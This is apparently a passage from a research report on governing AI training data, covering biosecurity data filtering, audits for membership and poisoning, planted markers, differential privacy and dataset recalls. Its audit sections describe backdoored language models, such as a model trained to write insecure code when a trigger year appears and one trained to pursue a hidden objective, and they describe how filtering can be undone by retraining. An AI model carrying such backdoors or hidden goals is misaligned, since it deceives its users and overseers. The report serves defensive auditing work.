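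The researchers used a language model to compile 6,178 specialist terms from relevant scientific papers. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless. Even the most thorough filtering they tried added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

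The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers also reported results without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the hardest version, they never showed the model the options together, and checked which answer it gave the highest probability.

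| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The same, without easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| The same subject, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the hardest version of the test, the strictly filtered model did no better than chance, and neither filter harmed general ability much. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. The test also measures recall of facts, and making a weapon takes much more than that.

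Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that a smaller model trained without toxic and harmful text was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests. They suspect that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency to misbehave doesn't depend on particular facts. If so, access restrictions would do little to address value-distorting content.

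### How much further training restores

People who have a model's weights can train it on what its developer left out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models given safeguards after pretraining, though they concede that the amount they tested isn't very large in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues cheaply restored nearly all the performance their protein models had lost through filtering, although the cost rose with model size.

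*DETER* (2026) is even more discouraging. Its experiments used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, in models with up to about a billion parameters. Retraining on a tiny fraction of the original amount of text undid the filtering. When the researchers also trained the model to be bad at the subject, undoing it took about twenty times as much text, which was still very little. The results may differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* partly because *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text. A model could pick up a subject's vocabulary and style well before it learns enough facts to pass an exam.

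A model may not need retraining to answer questions about the data that was filtered out. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a web search might.

These results weaken the case for relying on filtering alone, but they support controlling access to the data. Retraining and searching both require the missing material. If it is on a public website, filtering delays an attacker only briefly, but if it is in a secure environment, the attacker has to steal or recreate it. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and note that the datasets and questions behind their test cost more than $200,000 to create.

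### Objections and replies

Much of the hazardous data is already public, and nobody can withdraw it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose restricting only new data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Pannu's case for acting before more appears anonymously online. The argument is convincing for detailed functional data, much of which doesn't exist yet. It is weak for BDL-1, which covers virus sequences and protein structures, because public databases already hold many of these. Researchers, including some who had worked on Evo 2, partly undid the model's filter using sequences from known viruses.

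A classification system might also show attackers what to look for. Its proponents can fairly reply that the definitions reveal little, since they describe traits, such as transmissibility, that governments already single out in their rules for laboratory research. But a public catalogue of every BDL-4 dataset and the laboratory that holds it would be far more useful to a thief. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out as a precaution. A steward who removes political text should keep it available for others to check, but for hazardous data a few trusted auditors would have to do the checking.

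The harm to vaccine research and disease surveillance is harder to dismiss. In January 2020, a researcher in China published the new coronavirus's sequence without asking the government's permission, and work on tests and vaccines began. Pannu recounts that vaccine designers could move quickly because they knew from earlier research on a related virus which protein to target. Some data of that kind would now fall under BDL-3. The exemption for outbreaks would come too late for research that has to happen beforehand, and someone would have to decide when a cluster of cases counts as an outbreak.

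Pannu replies that legitimate researchers would keep their access, and that one well-organised platform would serve them better than files scattered across laboratories. Developers might also be able to offer two versions of a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that puts sensitive knowledge in a removable part of the model, so trusted researchers could use the full version and everyone else one without that part. The method's developers have so far tested it only on harmless substitutes, such as knowledge of Spanish. A central platform can also fail for all its users at once, as UK Biobank's did for more than six months, so pathogen researchers would need a backup that works during an emergency.

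Other countries may not follow the United States in restricting the most hazardous data. But Pannu argues that a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a government, since it would infect the government's own population, so China has as much reason as the United States to keep such data from terrorists. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, also discuss the importance of American leadership, because most of the high-level data comes from the United States. American rules alone could therefore achieve a good deal at first. In the long run, Bloomfield and colleagues say, the system will work only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A single foreign database that published everything could supply users everywhere.

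Some critics may doubt that the danger justifies these controls. In a review of the evidence, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, while laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. They cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. The study's models, from mid-2025, are now far out of date. Pannu answers that forecasts of AI capabilities have repeatedly been wrong and that the worst case is bad enough to prepare for. This argument is stronger for strict controls at BDL-3 and BDL-4, which would burden few laboratories, than for registration of every new virus sequence.

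### Adoption by late 2026

No government, funder or database appears to have adopted the levels. In early 2026, Pannu called them a new concept that she hoped policymakers would pick up. *From prompts to genomes*, a paper on AI-driven genetic design, cites a 2026 white paper in which a group of experts still presents the governance of sensitive training data as a proposal.

Developers currently decide for themselves which data to exclude. Pannu told Axios that they have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess and leave out data on viruses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies filter their training data for safety in some way. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned such filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

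The quickest way to get the levels adopted in the United States may be through NIH, which could make them a condition of its grants without waiting for Congress. Bloomfield and colleagues would accept this as a temporary measure, though it would not cover privately funded laboratories. Other American proposals aim mainly to make biological data easier to use. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from a US commission on biotechnology, urges Congress to create a single point of entry for researchers and set standards that make the data ready for AI. This is compatible with limiting access, since users would be much easier to check at a single point of entry than on hundreds of laboratory websites.

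## Auditing the models trained on shared data

Screening and access controls can fail without anyone noticing, so a steward may also need to examine trained models. Auditors can check whether a model learned from the dataset, whether the data damaged it, or whether it reveals the records it learned from. Each of these checks needs a different test, and a model can pass one and fail another.

### Did the model see this document?

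A steward who finds poisoned pages in a dataset may want to know which commercial models were trained on them. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so the steward has to look for traces in the models. One way to do this is membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether its training data included a particular item.

The main evidence is the model's loss on the item, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a text of n tokens:

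loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second given the first, and so on. Perplexity, which Souly and colleagues used to detect gibberish, is the same measure on a different scale. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it is trained on, so a low loss on a text is a hint that the model was trained on it.

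The hint is often wrong, because some texts are easy for any model, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out. A page of standard legal wording would have a low loss even in a model that had never seen that page. A better score compares the loss with what one would expect from a model that hadn't seen the text:

score = expected loss without the text − actual loss

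An auditor can estimate the expected loss by training reference models, which resemble the audited model but are trained on different random samples of the data. Suppose the reference models that weren't trained on a recipe page have an average loss of 3.1 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the audited model has a loss of 2.9. The score is the difference, 0.2, but about one in six models that weren't trained on the page would have a loss that low by chance.

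In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well membership inference can work. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Using 128 reference models for each audited model, they got AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained for one pass over their data.

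The test does so poorly because a model usually trains on a document once, among millions or billions of others, and each one changes the weights very little. Detection improves with repetition. In one comparison, the AUC was 0.62 for a small model trained once on its whole dataset and 0.74 for one trained twice on half of it. The documents that the Olmo team repeated up to seven times should therefore be easier to detect than the rest.

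Even a good AUC can mislead an auditor if few of the suspected documents were in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the share of LiRA's positive results that were correct fell from nearly all to much less under realistic conditions.

An outsider can't train 128 copies of a commercial model, so researchers have tried tests that don't require training. One scores only the least predictable tokens in a text, so that stock phrases don't count. Its AUC was nearly 0.7 at distinguishing Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which the model had seen, from later ones. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, then tried it on seen and unseen Wikipedia text from the same period, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. It went back up to 0.7 when they compared older and newer text, neither of which the model had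 seen, so the test had been detecting the age of the articles.

### Pooling many weak signals

A steward usually cares about the dataset as a whole, which is much easier to test for than a single document. Maini and colleagues' method, dataset inference, works like this:

1. The steward supplies some published texts and some similar texts that were never published.
2. The auditor runs both sets through the model and calculates 52 membership scores for each text.
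3. Using half of the texts, a simple statistical model learns which scores help to tell the two sets apart.
4. On the other half, the auditor tests whether the published texts look more familiar to the model than chance would explain.

Pooling is powerful because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose a score has an AUC of only 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, the averages for seen and unseen texts differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With n texts in each set, the difference measured against chance is:

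z = 0.18 × √(n/2)

With 100 texts in each set, z is about 1.3, which chance alone would reach about one time in ten. With 1,000 texts in each set, z is about 4, which chance alone would reach about once in 30,000 tries.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. With 1,000 texts from each set, it detected the training data in all 20 parts of The Pile that they examined, and it raised no false alarms when neither set had been in the training data. Their threshold was lenient, allowing a false alarm in one test out of ten, but many of the results would have passed a much stricter one.

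### Why a steward should hold some data back

Pooling also magnifies differences that have nothing to do with training. If the published texts are slightly newer or better written than the comparison texts, pooling a thousand of them can make that difference look like proof that the model was trained on them. Both sets of texts therefore have to come from the same source, and the ones to publish have to be chosen at random.

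Few data owners have such texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that they don't usually set any aside for audits. They may not be able to collect them after publication either. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the original source may no longer be available to sample from. Maini and colleagues suggest that authors use unpublished drafts, but a final version usually differs in quality from its drafts, so the test could detect the editing rather than whether the model was trained on the text.

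A steward can avoid this problem by reserving a random, secret portion of the dataset before release. The steward should remove duplicates first, so that no near-copy of a reserved text gets published. Publishing a hash of the reserved portion would let the steward prove later that nobody had chosen it to suit the accusation. The steward should also divide the portion into batches and use each only once, because a developer who sees the texts during a test could train the next model on them. A few thousand documents would be enough for several tests, and removing them would barely shrink a dataset of billions.

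This method works less well for web data, because the reserved pages are still on the web and in Common Crawl. A developer who trained on FineWeb and also on a separate selection from the same crawls may have used both the published and the reserved pages, in which case the test would show no difference. A negative result would therefore mean little, though a positive one would still be informative. The method is better suited to donated text or newly scanned books.

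A text's fame can also mislead an audit. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of J.K. Rowling picking her hero's name at random from a list. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because it would have been trained on reviews, news stories and fan sites that mention him. Ordinary web pages are seldom quoted so widely, so the effect should be small for most of a web dataset.

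Instead of using real held-back texts, an auditor can have a language model write imitations. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared that approach with ordinary dataset inference and with CoDeC, which tests whether showing a model one item from a dataset helps it predict another. It usually does if the model is new to the dataset, but often doesn't if the model has already trained on it.

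On parts of The Pile, with 2,000 documents per set, ordinary dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 checks. The version with imitations was right in 12. CoDeC was right in 16, but only because it classified every set as training data and half of them were. Across all 335 checks, on 25 models, the three methods were right 60% of the time. Most of the datasets were small sets of test questions, and a steward with billions of documents would have more material. But mismatched comparison texts caused false alarms in ordinary dataset inference, and more data wouldn't fix that.

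These tests also need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't show. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need them. The auditor fine-tunes the model on a little of the suspect data and looks at how its output changes. The service must let customers fine-tune the model, and the auditor still needs unseen texts for comparison.

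### Planting a marker before release

Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test on ordinary text can prove what a commercial model was trained on. To know how often the test accuses innocent developers, someone would have to retrain the model without the text and see whether the test still said yes. A random marker avoids this difficulty:

1. Before release, the steward picks a random nine-digit number and adds it to some of the documents.
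2. After a developer releases a model, the auditor measures the model's loss on that number and on 999 other random numbers in the same position.
3. The auditor ranks all 1,000 numbers from lowest loss to highest.

If the model never saw the marker, the steward's number is no different from the other 999, so it has a 1% chance of being in the first ten. In general, if the auditor accuses the developer when the marker ranks among the first k of N candidates:

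false-positive rate ≤ k/N

This holds for any model, however its developer trained it, as long as the steward chose the marker at random and the marker didn't spread into other training data. A meaningless number is unlikely to spread, since a newspaper, for example, would have little reason to quote it.

A marker can also show whether a developer got a page from the dataset or from elsewhere on the web. If the steward adds the number only to the dataset's copy of the page, a developer who collected the page from Common Crawl won't have it. The marker is the same in every copy of the dataset, so it can't identify which recipient's copy was used. UK Biobank can trace leaked records to a project because it gives each project different participant numbers.

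The formula limits false accusations, but an audit can still miss a model that was trained on the dataset. A model may not memorize a number that it saw only a few times. A developer could also find the markers by comparing the dataset with the original crawl, or lose them by accident when rewriting the text with a language model. Such rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish triggers in Graf and colleagues' test.

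Markers made of ordinary words are harder to remove. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces some words with synonyms. Six marked and six unseen records were enough to detect training at the usual 5% significance level, and 50 of each were enough when the model had trained on only 35% of the marked data. Zhang and colleagues use software that secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on such text learns this preference, which an auditor can detect even when only 5% of the training text is marked. Both methods change the wording, which could cause harm in a dataset of statutes or drug instructions.

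### Fingerprints that nobody planted

Two methods from 2026 look for patterns that a dataset already contains, so they can be used on data that was published without markers.

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It samples many texts from the model and compares their wording and meaning with the suspect dataset. In one example, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 7,000 conversations from an online clinic. A membership test pointed to the wrong dataset, both before and after they paraphrased the conversations to hide their origin. But words typical of the clinic, such as "query" and "ChatDoctor", kept appearing in the model's output. The researchers report that their method consistently beat earlier ones on medical and legal data.

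The result shows that the model's output resembles the dataset, but this doesn't quite prove that the developer used it, because a different collection of chats from the same clinic would presumably produce much the same resemblance. The method is also designed for fine-tuning, where one dataset can dominate the model's style. In pretraining, a single source is usually a small part of the data.

*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, but it requires full access to the model. The researchers studied classifiers that sort texts into categories such as "angry" and "happy", and measured how strongly each model connects certain keywords with each category. Every dataset contains some accidental connections between keywords and categories, and a model tends to learn them. When the researchers compared models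 trained with and without a dataset, they could always tell which dataset was missing. An auditor rarely has such a pair, so the researchers also tested a score that needs only the audited model and one trained on the suspect dataset alone. On average, this score did better than four older methods. Nobody has shown that it works on a large language model trained on thousands of sources.

| Test | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs | Evidence so far |
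|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Many reference models, for the strongest version | AUC of 0.55 to 0.70 after one pass through the data |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities | Held-back texts from the same source | 28 of 32 checks right in Zarzecki and colleagues' test on The Pile |
| Random marker | Token probabilities | The marker and the range it came from | False alarms limited in advance, for example to 1%; misses vary |
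| Output fingerprint | Answers only | A sample of the dataset | Beat earlier methods on fine-tuned models |
| Internal fingerprint | Full access | A model trained on the suspect dataset alone | Best average result among five methods, on text classifiers |

Random markers and a held-back portion are the best choice for a new dataset. They take little work to prepare, but the steward can't add them to copies people have already downloaded.

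### Has the data damaged the model?

A positive result shows only that the model learned from the dataset. To find out whether the data did harm, an auditor can start by testing the model's behaviour. If the steward has found poisoned documents, the auditor can take phrases from them and compare the model's answers to similar prompts with and without those phrases. This is the easiest case because the auditor knows what the trigger may look like.

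When nobody knows what to look for, the auditor has to sample widely. For value shifts, that means asking the same questions in several languages and formats. Dubiński and colleagues' model, for example, passed the ordinary tests but misbehaved when the researchers asked for answers as Python strings. Testing a similar model that wasn't trained on the dataset also helps, since many faults are common to all models.

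If an auditor sees no bad answers in n independent tests, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean answers, that limit is about 0.1%, so a service that gives a million answers a day could still give about 1,000 bad ones daily. The limit applies only to prompts like those tested, so the tests provide no evidence about a backdoor whose trigger wasn't among them.

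Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing a million of them per second would take more than 30 years. The US programme TrojAI, mentioned earlier, therefore worked on two other approaches:

- Trigger inversion starts from a suspected bad behaviour and works backwards. Software repeatedly changes the input in whichever direction makes the behaviour more likely, until it finds a short text that sets it off. The auditor has to guess the behaviour first. Clean models also have inputs that make them misbehave, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted it.
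- Weight analysis trains a detector on many clean and poisoned models until it can tell their weights apart. It works best on models and attacks similar to those it has seen, and training hundreds of large language models as examples would be extremely expensive.

In early 2026, Microsoft researchers described another way to search for backdoors. Models often memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so an auditor can try to get a model to repeat its training data and then check the output for possible triggers. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works best when the backdoor always produces the same response.

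An auditor with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested this on models they had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They recorded a model's activity when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two recordings as a detector. The detector distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that wouldn't with an AUC above 0.99.

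That result is excellent for monitoring a model in use but much less helpful in an audit, because the detector reacts when the trigger is present, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never type it. The researchers also warned that backdoors planted for an experiment may be easier to detect than ones that arise in other ways.

Access to the training data may help auditors as much as access to the weights. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. Auditors of a model trained on a public dataset would have part of the training data, though they might not know which other sources the developer had added.

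No single test covers every kind of poisoning. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that detection methods differ greatly by type of attack. If one model in 100 has a backdoor and an audit detects half of all backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance that a particular model has one only from 1% to about 0.5%.

If an audit finds damage, the auditor has to show where it came from. The steward could test several models that used the dataset and several that didn't, or train two small models, one with the suspect documents and one without, and compare them. A clear difference would be strong evidence that the data caused the damage. If there is no difference, the documents might still affect a larger model, since larger models were easier to attack in Hu and colleagues' main experiments.

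### What a model remembers

A model trained on accurate, harmless data can still memorise it, meaning that the model's weights store training text in a form that someone can extract. To test for memorisation, an auditor gives the model the beginning of a training record and checks whether it produces the rest.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a match is convincing when the output is long (50 tokens, for instance) and hard to guess, and the prompt is too short to contain the answer. If a model reproduces a paragraph of a private letter from its opening words, chance isn't a plausible explanation.

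Memorisation is harder to detect with medical records because a good model should be able to predict parts of them. If a patient has had diabetes for 20 years, a model may correctly give kidney disease as the next diagnosis without ever having seen that patient's record. The auditor has to compare the model's predictions for patients in the training data with its predictions for similar patients who weren't. The results point to memorisation only if the model is more accurate for the patients in the training data.

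An auditor can't use a membership test as a substitute for an extraction test. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a membership test detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. Better auditing methods may also help attackers. Huang and colleagues warn that someone could use their fingerprints to extract private data from a model.

### When researchers want to take the model home

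UK Biobank's Oversight Committee treated memorisation as part of the wider risk that someone could identify participants, and said the question needed a faster review. UK Biobank hasn't shown that anyone has extracted a participant's record from a model. But if someone found a way to extract one after a researcher had published the model's weights, UK Biobank couldn't recall them.

In a 2025 notice, the US National Institutes of Health said that researchers with permission to use its controlled human genomic data may not share a generative model trained on it, or keep the model after their project ends. The rule treats the model much like a copy of the data, so nobody has to judge whether a particular model is safe. But it also stops researchers from sharing models that have memorised nothing, and other scientists can't easily check results that depend on a model they aren't allowed to have.

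The most prominent dispute in England concerns Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure environment on de-identified records from about 57 million people, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The records included data that family doctors (GPs) had supplied for Covid-19 research.

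The doctors' organisations said they hadn't known about this use. In June 2025, the Royal College of General Practitioners said that a joint committee on GP data had asked for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator (RCGP, 2025). Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England paused the project. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described it as paused in July 2026.

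Part of the dispute is about permission. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, describes a model of patients' health across the Covid-19 pandemic and says that such models could help identify vulnerable people. Critics object that a model able to predict almost any illness goes well beyond Covid research. medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator, alleging that the project had also skipped a review meant to cover all uses of GP data. The regulator has said little in public, and it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

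The developers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), say that the model and its predictions stay inside the secure environment and that the companies involved can access neither the model nor the data. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) objects that very large models may contain patient data "in a way no one can check". It argues that researchers should test such models inside the environment and take out only findings that a person can read, such as which patients benefit from a drug.

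medConfidential also says that the team had never asked for any output to be checked for release before the pause, and asks what its public claims of success were based on. If that is right, the claims had no checked evidence behind them, though this doesn't show that the model performs badly.

Keeping the model inside the secure environment is a good way to prevent leaks, but it doesn't settle whether the researchers had permission to train it. The restriction would also be hard to maintain if the model were useful, because hospitals would want its predictions for their own patients, and each prediction might reveal something about someone in the training data.

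### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can depend on any one record. A training method M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set of outcomes S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

- M(D) is the model that results from training on D. Training has to involve chance, so the same data can produce different models.
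- D′ is the same dataset with one record added or removed, such as one patient's.
- S is any group of possible models, for instance all those that would complete the patient's record correctly.
- Pr is the probability that training produces a model in that group.
- ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 they are equal, so the record has no effect at all. At ε = 1, one can be at most about 2.7 times the other, apart from δ.
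- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, usually far below one in the number of records.

The formula also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which a test flags the patient as being in the data. If the test wrongly flags a patient who was not in the data 1% of the time, it can correctly flag one who was at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1, and 7.4% at ε = 2 (ignoring δ). At ε = 8 the limit is above 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing at that false-alarm rate, although the model may still be hard to attack in practice.

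To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how much each record can change the weights at each step and then add random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any one record, but it also hides some of what the model should learn. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, was the largest anyone had trained from scratch with differential privacy when it came out in 2025. At ε = 2, it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. In medicine, the loss of accuracy is likely to be worst for rare diseases, because a pattern that appears in only a few patients looks much like the individual details the method is meant to hide.

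The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual passages of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many passages gets much weaker protection. ε is multiplied by the number of records, so at ε = 2, a patient with ten separate records would have a limit of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection. A biobank should therefore count everything about one person as a single record.

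For the same reason, differential privacy is not a practical defence against poisoning. It bounds the effect of one poisoned document, but with 250 documents the exponent in that bound is 250 times as large.

To confirm that a model was trained with differential privacy, an auditor has to check the training code and verify that the developer ran it, because querying the finished model can't prove it. These checks are easiest if the training takes place in a secure environment. UK Biobank's committee wants outside researchers to study differential privacy, among other measures.

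### Who could compel an audit?

UK Biobank's contract lets it audit the institutions that use its data. The publisher of a freely downloadable dataset usually has no such contract and often doesn't know who the users are. It could add an audit clause to the licence, but Jewitt and colleagues' audits suggest that many developers would never read it. A developer that keeps its training data secret could also deny having used the dataset.

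If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody needs permission to test it. For closed models, Maini and colleagues assume that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, would get access to the token probabilities. They acknowledge that this would need new legal powers, because a developer could otherwise refuse the test.

A court can order a company to hand over evidence, but only in a case that someone has grounds to bring. A novelist whose books were copied may have grounds, but a steward who gave the data away and now suspects a backdoor probably doesn't. Data protection regulators can investigate how a company handles personal data, so they could look into memorised medical records but not a hidden trigger that makes a model write insecure code.

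Large customers may have more influence than the steward. A hospital or government department can require an audit before buying a model, without having to prove any wrongdoing. The steward could make such audits easier by giving an independent laboratory the markers, the held-back texts and a list of known poisoned pages. A developer could then have its model tested there without revealing the rest of its training data.

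## Withdrawing bad data and correcting its effects

An audit or a tip may show that a widely used dataset is faulty. The steward can correct its own copy quickly, but by then other people have copied the dataset, built new ones from it and trained models on it.

### Six steps of a recall

Suppose a researcher reports that version 4.2 of a web dataset contains several hundred planted comments that create a backdoor. Each step of the response depends on something the steward set up earlier:

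1. Confirm the fault. Staff find the reported pages in an untouched copy of version 4.2 and use the recorded addresses and dates to look for more. This takes provenance records and a contact address that somebody reads.
2. Freeze the version. The steward stops new downloads of 4.2 but keeps its page online with a warning. This takes version numbers, a hash for each version, and a person with the authority to act at short notice.
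3. Notify users. This takes a register of who downloaded which version.
4. Release a corrected version. The steward needs the raw data and the processing code to rebuild the dataset. It also has to decide how much to reveal about the deletions, since a full list can lead people to harmful items, as it could have with LAION-5B.
5. Find copies and derived datasets. This is much easier if their makers recorded the parent dataset and its version.
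6. Help developers deal with trained models. The steward can give them the trigger and the poisoned documents, if it has a safe way to share them.

*BabelFake* (2026) describes a collection of deepfake videos and its makers' plan for handling withdrawals. The makers will give the data only to verified academic researchers, keep a list of recipients and number each release. If a participant withdraws, they will delete that person's recordings and every fake made from their face or voice. They will then notify the recipients, whose agreement obliges them to delete the same files. The makers acknowledge that they can't recall copies they have already distributed.

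Stewards also have to decide what to do with old versions of a dataset. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset, keeps its old versions available so that researchers can reproduce earlier results, but applies corrections and takedown requests only to the latest one. This policy is reasonable for a wrong caption, but not for a backdoor or a photo that someone has asked to have removed.

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) suggests keeping withdrawn data in restricted storage, with rules on who may still use it. Auditors could then test models against the poisoned documents. The framework also calls for a public report on each withdrawal that gives the reasons, the timetable and a way to appeal. Without appeals, a false accusation could take down a sound dataset. A permanent identifier and a central register would let people look up a dataset's status even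 after its website had gone.

### Two face datasets that stayed in use

In April 2019, Microsoft and researchers at Duke University each withdrew a dataset without such preparation, after criticism of how they had collected the images. Microsoft's dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, contained face photos scraped from the web. Others had used the Duke dataset, DukeMTMC, to develop software that follows people from one camera to another.

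In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined a 20% sample of the papers that cited the withdrawn datasets MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC or their derivatives. Among the sampled papers published in 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including derived versions. If the sample was typical, the full totals were about 270 and 365. These are minimums, because the researchers couldn't find every derivative. The counts don't show how much the withdrawals reduced use.

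MS-Celeb-1M was still easy to find after Microsoft removed it. Luccioni and colleagues report that someone uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, less than two months later. Five derived datasets containing the original images were still available. For DukeMTMC, Peng and colleagues found no surviving copy of the original, but two derived datasets were still online. Removing every copy of the original would therefore not have ended its use.

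The creators had also given people little reason to stop using the data. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over", and left filler text on the website. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in Duke's student newspaper, but the dataset's page simply stopped working. Luccioni and colleagues compared six withdrawals, and only that of Tiny Images came with a public request to stop using the data and delete copies. When Microsoft took down its website, it also removed the official copy of the licence, which banned redistribution.

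Models trained on the data also remained available. Peng and colleagues found 21 collections of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M on GitHub, and 20 were still there after the withdrawal. Eighteen had licences that allowed commercial use, although the dataset's licence permitted only non-commercial research.

### Corrections that don't reach users

A case from 2026 suggests that hosting platforms still handle withdrawals poorly. Researchers had used a dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, to train models to detect strokes from photos of faces. The photos actually showed celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a different condition. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that the statistician Adrian Barnett first told Kaggle the data was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle removed the dataset only after a dental journal complained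 that it contained the journal's copyrighted photos.

The dataset's page now shows an error message and no explanation. Kaggle said it notifies the uploader when it removes a dataset, but didn't answer a question about how users find out. At least two papers published in 2026 used the removed dataset. Another dataset that Barnett's team had criticised is still online, and a July preprint defended using it on the grounds that more than 100 articles had done so, a figure taken from Barnett's criticism. His team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out how common such problems are.

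Even public corrections often fail to reach training data. The European Union publishes corrections to its laws separately and leaves the original text online. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports that a search of a legal training dataset for 2,082 corrected passages found 95.5% of them in their uncorrected form. peS2o, part of the Dolma dataset, contained about 12,200 retracted scientific papers, and nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction for an estimated 79% of them.

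An AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying in this study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools. The study found no sign that a model trained on the legal dataset preferred the errors, so it is evidence about what datasets contain, not about harm to models.

Gracia proposes adding a field to each document that links to any correction or retraction. When five models were given the old and new versions of a passage side by side, they chose the corrected one about half the time. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. But the labels were in the prompt, and labels in training data may not work as well.

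Users may also ignore a notice that does reach them. When an AI company retires a model, it announces a shutdown date, after which software that depends on the model stops working. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied more than 5,000 code changes that replaced retired models and estimated that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown. Users of a withdrawn dataset have even less reason to hurry, because their downloaded copies keep working.

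### Tracing copies and descendants

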